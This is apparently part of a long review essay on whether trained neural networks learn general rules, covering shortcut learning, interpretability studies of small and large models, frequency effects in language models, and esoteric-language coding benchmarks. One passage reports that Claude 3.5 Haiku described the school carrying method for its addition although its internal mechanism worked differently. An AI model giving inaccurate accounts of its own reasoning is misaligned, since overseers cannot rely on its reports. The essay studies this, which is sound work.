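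In the most biased training data, half the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could then succeed by learning to answer with the fourth token if the third was an A token, and with the fifth otherwise. Reversing the roles makes this shortcut wrong every time. The shortcut also requires memorising which group each token belongs to, for 100 tokens in a small vocabulary and 10,000 in a large one. Comparing the third token with the first two works for any vocabulary. This difference probably explains why the networks with small vocabularies failed the reversed test and those with large ones passed.

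The researchers confirmed the difference by altering the networks' internal activity. They replaced the average signal for one pattern with the average signal for another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. When the network first became accurate, the answer changed in 5% of cases with 100 tokens and two patterns, and in 95% with ten patterns. Much longer training had a similar effect, even with a small vocabulary.

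The network's design mattered less. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, showed the same dependence on vocabulary, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. On the same data, a transformer with half a million parameters learned the rule directly, while one with 86 million first learned a statistical shortcut. These results count against the claim that a network needs built-in variables to apply an abstract rule, because networks without them passed the reversed test, in which tokens filled roles they had never filled in training.

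Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each task had eight hidden weights w, and each example paired an input x with an output y, equal to w · x plus noise. The researchers varied how many different sets of weights appeared in training.

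The lowest possible training loss comes from averaging the training weights according to how well they fit the examples in the prompt. For example, suppose the tasks have a single weight, which is 1 or 3 in training, and the right weight for a new task is 2.5. With enough examples, this strategy will settle on 3 instead of 2.5. Networks trained on up to about 16,000 tasks behaved like this. Networks trained on more than about 33,000 behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that can estimate any weights, and they did well on new tasks. Ridge regression does not give the lowest possible training loss, so, as with diffusion models, the networks generalised because they did not fully minimise their training loss.

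Lake and Baroni used this kind of variety to address their own earlier result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own grammar for translating invented words. The transformer had to work out each grammar from examples in the prompt. On a new task, people followed the intended rules about 81% of the time, and the network did about equally well. A network trained this way also made errors on less than 1% of the commands in the original "jump" test, which requires using a new word in familiar kinds of commands. But it still got every command wrong when the required action sequence was longer than any in training.

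### Hiding the irrelevant text

Another way to prevent a shortcut is to hide the information it uses. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two ways of training the same six-layer transformer to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. An ordinary chain-of-thought model sees everything written so far. A recursive model starts a separate context for each subtask, such as double(2), and passes only the answer back. The table gives accuracy by length, relative to a limit of 595 tokens on the training problems:

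| Length relative to the limit | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model's accuracy on long problems is close to chance, since guessing a digit would be right about 10% of the time, but the two models are equally good on problems of familiar length. The paper proves that a slightly larger ordinary transformer can simulate the recursive one, so the ordinary method permits the right solution. It also permits simpler solutions that happen to fit the training data. For example, if an intermediate result often equals the final answer in the training problems, a network can learn to copy that result.

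The paper illustrates the same danger with strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. If the training strings have at most four digits, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings can be simpler than one that counts, and in that case a preference for simplicity will favour the wrong rule. Simplicity alone may therefore not be enough to lead a network from limited data to a general method.

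The ordinary model's failure may have other causes too. Its long test problems included token positions that never occurred in training, whereas the recursive model mostly worked in short contexts. Recursion also does not help with subtasks that are new. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest problems, where some subtasks were longer than those in training. The training data also showed how to divide each problem, so the recursive model did not have to discover this on its own.

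### Programs and moving balls

Generalisation is often partial. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) gave transformers 1,000 inputs and outputs of an unknown formula and had them write the formula. The researchers enumerated about 7 million formulas with up to six operators, such as addition and sine, so they could measure how far each test formula was from the training data in both structure and behaviour (roughly, the shape of its graph).

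Researchers first changed how often different kinds of formulas appeared in training, always using a million examples. Training on a sample that varied in both structure and behaviour gave about 19% correct first attempts on every test set. A sample chosen only for varied behaviour gave 30.5% on similar test formulas but about 10% on the others. In a second experiment, the networks trained only on formulas near the centre of the range and were tested on formulas both inside and outside that central region. New behaviour made no difference, with 13.1% correct in both cases, but new structure reduced the score from 18.8% to 13.0%.

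Voigt and colleagues describe the networks' generalisation as a kind of fuzzy retrieval, because the unfamiliar formulas they got right tended to be closer to the training data than those they got wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, but a network that applies general rules imperfectly could show the same pattern. The networks also scored 13% on new structures, far above the near-zero scores in the letter-shift task. Some of the drop may occur because the outlying formulas are harder even for a model that has seen similar ones. Larger networks did better, but each further gain of the same size required several times more computing power, and the gap for new structures remained. The networks did not write chains of thought, and doing so might have changed the results.

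Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test with video in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple physical laws. Each model had to generate the rest of a video from its first few frames. For balls moving in a straight line, the training speeds ranged from 1 to 4. The largest model, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range and 0.427 when they were outside it. More data and larger models reduced the error within the training range but had little effect on the error outside it.

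Results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. The test combinations still did not appear in training, so the improvement was a form of compositional generalisation.

But the models did not seem to have learned the underlying laws. After training only on slow and fast balls, a model given a ball of medium speed tended to make it slow or fast. This was interpolation by the usual definition, because the speed was between those in the training examples. Yet the model broke the rule that an undisturbed ball keeps its speed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the closest training cases. When a test object combined a familiar colour and shape in a new way, a model tended to preserve the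 colour and change the shape to match an object it had seen.

### What predicts success

The amount of training data alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will generalize beyond it. Training on a hundred times more video barely improved predictions for new speeds, while adding a few examples of a missing combination fixed the letter-shift networks. Variety helps most when it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or when it makes the shortcut harder to learn than the rule. It also tends to help only with the property that varies, so a network trained on many grammars can still fail on longer outputs.

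Practice with the component steps is closer to a requirement. A model cannot infer the meaning of an arbitrary symbol that its data never defines, although it could in principle infer how a ball moves at a new speed. Learning the components separately may still not be enough, because the model must also track intermediate results and the remaining steps. Writing these down helped, and so did training on a few short chains of steps.

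Architecture matters most when the training data allow a shortcut. With a large vocabulary, even a network without attention learned the pattern rule. In the expression task, however, more than one rule fitted the training data, and restricting the information the network could use made a large difference. The researchers supplied this restriction, a form of inductive bias, and it worked because they already knew which information was irrelevant.

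It is uncertain how far these findings apply to models trained on the web. A web corpus is much more varied than any of these datasets, which should make many shortcuts unreliable. But the variety is uneven. If a task appears millions of times in one form and rarely in any other, a large model could learn either a shortcut or the general rule, as the small networks could.

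## What do trained networks compute internally?

In the experiments with controlled data, researchers mostly inferred a network's method from its answers, but different methods can give the same answers. The critics' third premise, that the model has no separate mechanism for reasoning, is about what is inside the network. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability look there to try to work out what calculation a trained network performs.

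### Reading activations and changing them

For every token it processes, a transformer calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some fact from these activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that fact. This alone proves little about what the network computes, because the network may never use the information, and the probe may have computed the fact itself. For example, the activations for "36 + 59" presumably identify both numbers, so a powerful enough probe could learn to add them even if the network cannot.

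Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe found. Researchers keep the input the same, change the activations to represent a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match. If they change the activations for an empty square to those for a black disc, and the network then predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board, its output must depend on that representation. But an intervention covers only the inputs that researchers try, and it can fail simply because they altered the wrong activations.

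### Addition on a clock face

The clearest case of a network learning an algorithm involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for operations like this and tested them on the rest. On modular division, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the half of the table it had not seen. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

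Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network treated numbers as angles:

1. It represents the numbers a and b by the cosine and sine of angles A and B, like positions on a clock face.
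2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer c, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). This is highest when C is the same direction as A + B.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 7 and 8 means adding angles of 210 and 240 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. The identities then give cos(A + B) = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and sin(A + B) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1. The wrap-around needs no separate step because the sum, 450 degrees, is the same direction as 90 degrees.

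With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would be about 3 degrees apart and would get almost the same score. The network therefore used five circles at once, on which the numbers wrap around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. Neighbours are far apart on most of these circles, so if all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing the parts that belonged to the five circles ruined its performance, while removing the rest slightly improved it. They also tracked how the algorithm formed during training. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric method while still relying on those answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only when it discarded them. The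 training included weight decay, which penalises large parameters and so favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers.

The network was trained only on the cross-entropy loss for the right answer plus this penalty, so training a network to match data can produce an algorithm. But the example is very small, and every number in the test had appeared in training in different pairs. The network has no learned embedding for a 114th number, so it could not place one on the circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) found that fairly small changes to the network's design or settings led it to learn a different algorithm that also gave the right answers.

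### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023). Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no rules or picture of the board. The network's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A network trained without the games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

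A probe trained on the network's activations got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, and compared the network's list of legal moves with the moves allowed on the altered board. The list had 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which is hard to explain if the network only looks up similar games.

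The first probes had to be nonlinear, meaning that they could do some calculation of their own. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that a much simpler probe was enough if it distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" instead of "black" from "white". The network seems to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. A probe can therefore give weak results because researchers chose the wrong categories.

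A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual neurons (single units in the network) to learn how the network works out the state of the board. Many neurons seemed to apply a narrow rule to a few squares. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4 and C4 have probably changed colour. The post's best guess was that the network has many independent rules for particular places, rather than one rule for trapping discs that it applies everywhere, though its evidence did not rule out a more general method alongside them.

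Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled positions, and looked at which other positions it labelled alike. They repeated this with many sets of labels to see which boards the network tended to treat as the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.84. The trained transformer scored lowest, 0.46, on different boards that had the same legal moves.

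It had apparently grouped boards by what mattered for predicting the next move. But in the same study, when the researchers fine-tuned it on a larger dataset to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network trained on that task from scratch. It had learned a lot about the board from predicting moves, even if 100 random labels weren't enough to show this.

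### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated the turns by computer, using either shortest routes, shortest routes with some random variation, or random wandering. The networks did well on two of the usual tests of whether a model has learned a map. Given a start and a destination, they produced legal turns almost 100% of the time, and probes could identify the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases.

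The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes alike when both had led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a map should do this, because the same continuations are possible for both routes. Networks trained on shortest routes did so only about a tenth of the time, and the one trained on random wandering about half the time. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-wandering network's directions. It included many streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets or run in impossible directions.

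An inconsistent map matters when something unexpected happens. When the researchers forced the networks to take a different legal turn at 1% of the turns, as a road closure might, the success rate of those trained on efficient routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The network trained on random wandering did much better, presumably because its training included reaching destinations from all sorts of odd places. Yet its map was also badly wrong, so robust behaviour does not guarantee an accurate internal model.

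### Planetary orbits

The 2025 study repeated this kind of test with physics. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this law.

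Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force instead of the next position. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of test points and got five different formulas,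 all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. With a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the network could not have inferred a planet's mass from the coordinates. The simulated planets did not pull on one another and were far lighter than their sun, so their masses had no effect on their paths. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The test on our own solar system avoids it, because they scaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1, which cancels the masses. The network only had to predict a force that points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance, and it still failed.

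One reason may be that predicting the orbits did not require forces. The simulation produced them by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned Kepler's description perfectly could not have lowered its loss further by learning Newton's.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token with its own random embedding. The network therefore started with no information about which positions were close together, and it never fully learned this. In the published network, the best straight-line fit between embeddings and true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Such a network can hardly calculate an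 inverse-square law without accurate distances. Finer intervals make this worse, since doubling their number requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of positions, according to a formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to smaller experiments.

They therefore gave the network plain coordinates, with some noise added during training so that it would learn to tolerate its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler had done. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force. Basic mechanics explains why this might happen. Over a short time step Δt,

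next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it can only learn the acceleration caused by gravity.

Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose this restriction, and their simplified orbits all had a sun of the same mass. But the assumption that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next holds in much of physics and isn't specific to gravity. Their result makes it unlikely that the prediction task itself kept Vafa's network from finding forces.

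Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received whole orbits with the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points and had to fill in the missing values, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have lacked the ability to recognise where it applied.

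### Two-step questions and sums in Claude

Tracing a calculation through a large language model is much harder, because each neuron tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The substitute approximates the model's calculations using millions of features, which are patterns of activity that usually have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The researchers used it to trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the result by intervening in the original model.

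One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". The model had therefore worked out an intermediate fact that was not in the prompt and used it in a second step. The tracing also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both memorised association and two-step inference to produce a single answer.

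To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number in any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so the estimate and the last digit together are enough to give 95. The features for the last digits were also active outside ordinary sums, which copying from remembered sums would not explain. For example, they were active in a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

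When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The researchers found nothing inside the model that matched this account. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned its own method for doing sums. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence about its mechanism, whether the explanation describes careful reasoning or a guess.

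Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The substitute model also leaves out part of what the original model does.

Other studies of arithmetic differ on how orderly the mechanism is. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama 3 8B and similar models use a "bag of heuristics", with neurons that respond to patterns such as a result between 150 and 180. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied a close relative of Llama 3 8B and found numbers arranged on a helix, which the model appeared to rotate much as the small network rotated its clock faces. Both accounts could be partly right, because the model might build the rotation out of neurons that respond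 to narrow patterns.

### Symbols made of vectors

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's old objection was about structure. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that only added up the word embeddings would represent both sentences identically. To distinguish them, a network has to record which animal is the subject and which is the object.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky described a way to represent which word fills which role using lists of numbers. His method assigns a list to each word and each role, then multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in its role's list. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Cats as subject is then (2, 0, 1, 0) and dogs as object is (0, 1, 0, 3), which add up to (2, 1, 1, 3). With the animals swapped, the total is (1, 2, 3, 1). Adding the words without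 their roles gives (3, 4) in both cases.

Smolensky presented this as a way to build networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a study led from Yale University, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn something similar through training. They fitted a formula of this kind to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the formula's values and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

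They studied seven language models and examined one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail, testing it on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. On every task, the model's accuracy with the substituted activations was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy. The formula had to use roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and let each token's activations include information about earlier tokens.

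The formula also let the researchers edit one part of a representation at a time. While the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the numbers for "3 in this position" and added those for "8 in this position", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite", and the model usually continued as if the economists had been polite. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

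A network could pass these tests by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs of word and role when fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. If the network stored each pair separately, the formula could match the unfamiliar items to their places only by chance, which with three items means being right one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. The networks had evidently built the pairs from reusable parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had said a system of thought needs.

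But the structure is only approximate. In one test, a decoder learned to reconstruct a sentence from the activations of GPT-OSS-20b at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the model's own activations and 96% from the formula's tidier version of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks closely approximate symbol systems but don't exactly implement them. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, whose pattern appears only from a distance. The study used short prompts built from templates, and the researchers had to propose the roles themselves. It describes how a model represents information but does not explain how the model produces those representations or computes with them.

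Other researchers have found components that do some of the calculating. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer, while pretrained language models completed patterns such as ABA. Some heads converted tokens into abstract roles, others predicted the next role, and a third group converted that role back into a token. The small networks in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* also developed heads of the first type, but applied the pattern by rotating their activations.

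### Algorithms and patchworks

The third premise is false as a general claim about trained networks. Researchers can write down the algorithm that the modular addition network uses, and Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin". These are small pieces of reasoning, as critics could fairly point out. Nobody has traced how a current reasoning model solves a hard mathematical problem, so it is unknown whether such a model has anything like a general mechanism. But the critics' argument requires that it has none, which nobody has shown.

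A good test score doesn't show which kind of mechanism a network has. The symbolic-mechanisms study offers the cleanest comparison because its networks differed only in their training data. All of them were nearly perfect on new problems of the familiar kind. But swapping the internal signals for the two patterns changed the answer in 98% of cases in networks trained on data where any token could fill either role, and almost never in networks trained on data where each token had a fixed role. Similarly, the taxi networks gave near-perfect directions even though they also produced streets that don't exist.

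The evidence also partly supports critics such as Melanie Mitchell, whose suggestion that models depend on many brittle heuristics fits the Othello neurons and the taxi map well. However, a patchwork of rules is not always brittle, because it fails only when a new problem needs a rule that is missing. Othello has only 64 squares, so enough local rules could cover every position correctly. School addition relies on a table of 200 column cases, and people call it an algorithm because those cases cover sums of any length.

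Orderly representations also do not settle whether a network can reason beyond its training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new combinations even though their activations have a systematic structure. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may create orderly representations only for combinations that occur in the data. The word–role pairs in their test were new to the formula, but many of them were very probably in GPT-OSS-20b's training data.

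Most of these studies looked at what a network does before it writes the first token of its answer. A model that writes out its steps can use a small mechanism, such as Claude's table of last digits, many times in one answer.

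## Do language models do worse on tasks that are rare in their training data?

A model that had fully learned a rule would apply it equally well to common and rare cases, while one that had only stored answers would succeed on the common cases and fail on the rest. Researchers can test for this difference without examining the network's internals by comparing the model's accuracy on two versions of a task that need the same reasoning, one common in human writing and one rare. A gap shows that the model depends on familiarity in some way, but it may still have learned a rule that it applies less reliably to unfamiliar material.

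### Sums, ciphers and altered word problems

In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers occurred in the Pile, a public text collection, and tested open models pretrained on it. The models did arithmetic far better with frequent numbers. In some tests, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Multiplying by 24 takes the same steps as multiplying by 23, so a model that had mastered the steps would not show this gap. But frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which may make them easier for other reasons. Outsiders cannot repeat the count for today's commercial models because the developers do not publish their training data.

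*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found a similar effect using ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 was much better at undoing a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at undoing rarer shifts. It also decoded 51% of messages when they were likely sequences of words but only 13% when they were unlikely ones, although the decoding steps were the same.

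We would expect this from a system that combines an uncertain calculation with knowledge of which texts are likely. Suppose a model has to choose between two words that differ by one letter. Based on its decoding alone, the right word is 20 times as likely as the wrong one, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in text. Multiplying the odds makes the wrong word 5 times as likely as the right one. If the decoding were more reliable and made the right word 2,000 times as likely, the right word would still be 20 times as likely after accounting for how common each word is.

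A model that calculates more reliably should therefore depend less on frequency, though the effect may persist in hard cases. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues found roughly this pattern in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

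In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks. One task was addition in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base ten, 34 + 28 is 62. In base nine, 4 + 8 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 63. Another task used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4 did consistently worse on the altered tasks, but it still solved some of them, which pure recitation would not explain.

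Tools can reduce this kind of effect. Critics had found that GPT models did badly on letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets, such as those Mitchell and Lewis used. In 2024, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that a version of GPT-4 did well on them when it could write and run code.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took word problems from a standard school-level test and changed the names and numbers. The best models lost little accuracy. They lost much more when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and by about 65% for the worst-affected model, which was a small one. Almost every number in an ordinary school problem matters,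 so a model could do well on such problems by learning to use every number given.

### Failures that rarity does not fully explain

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many results of this kind. It classifies the *GSM-Symbolic* findings as a robustness problem, because the models' performance changes even though the logic of the task stays the same. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program can also change performance. The review reports that models struggle more with abstract or unfamiliar subject matter.

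Some failures have causes besides rarity. In the reversal curse, a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot work out that "B is A". Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Text less often goes from parent to celebrity, but the training method also matters. Song and colleagues cite evidence that the problem does not affect BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

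Language models also make mistakes when they count letters, partly because they receive tokens instead of letters. In multiplication, some models get the first digit of a product right more often than the last, even though the last digit is easier to find with the method taught in school. For 47 × 83, the last digit requires only 7 × 3, while the first depends on the whole calculation. A model that estimates the size of the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding, could get the first digit right without using the full method.

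A review of failures cannot show how often models succeed, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure. Such a review also dates quickly. Theirs describes o1 and o3-mini as state of the art, and both are now old. They recommend a lasting collection of difficult cases that researchers would rerun on each new generation of models.

### Documents that show a procedure

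In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated which training documents a model draws on when it answers questions. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training. They applied these to 5 million documents and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

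The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but rarely the answer to a mathematical one. The influential documents differed from one factual question to the next, while a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in words or in code.

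This result counts against the simplest version of the paraphrase hypothesis, in which a model finds a solved example and rewords it. If models learn procedures instead, difficulty should depend on how rare the procedure is, so a sum that nobody has written down can still be easy. But influence functions are approximate, and the study's 5 million documents are a small sample of a pretraining corpus. The study also tested only common procedures, so it could not show how well a model handles a rare one.

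### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

An obscure programming language offers a way to separate familiar procedures from unfamiliar ones. The method for sorting a list is common knowledge, but instructions for doing it in that language are rare. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character.
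- Befunge-98 programs are grids, and the computer can read them up, down, left or right.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays.
- Unlambda builds every program out of a few functions that act on one another.

All five are Turing-complete, which means that, with enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that Python can.

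Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems in four tiers of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. For the esoteric languages, the researchers put documentation in the prompt. In some conditions they added three solved examples or up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code.

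OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the highest score in any esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with feedback. No model solved anything above the easiest tier. Giving models solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs that crashed or gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

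The first version of the study, from March 2026, drew a strong conclusion from similar results. Sharma and Chopra's project page for *EsoLang-Bench* states that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The revised paper says the results are consistent with scarce training data being the cause but do not prove it. The project page also reported that agents with access to tools did about twice as well as models without them, an early sign that the test conditions mattered. OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck.

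### The same problems with files and an interpreter

In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) extended this work considerably in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, which tested six coding agents. Each was a language model in a harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could test its programs without limit and submit up to three answers to each problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

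The table compares GPT-5.4's best results in the first study with the two strongest agents in the second. The repository counts are the numbers of public projects on the website GitHub that carry the language's label:

| Language | Repositories | GPT-5.4, first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
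| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | – | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

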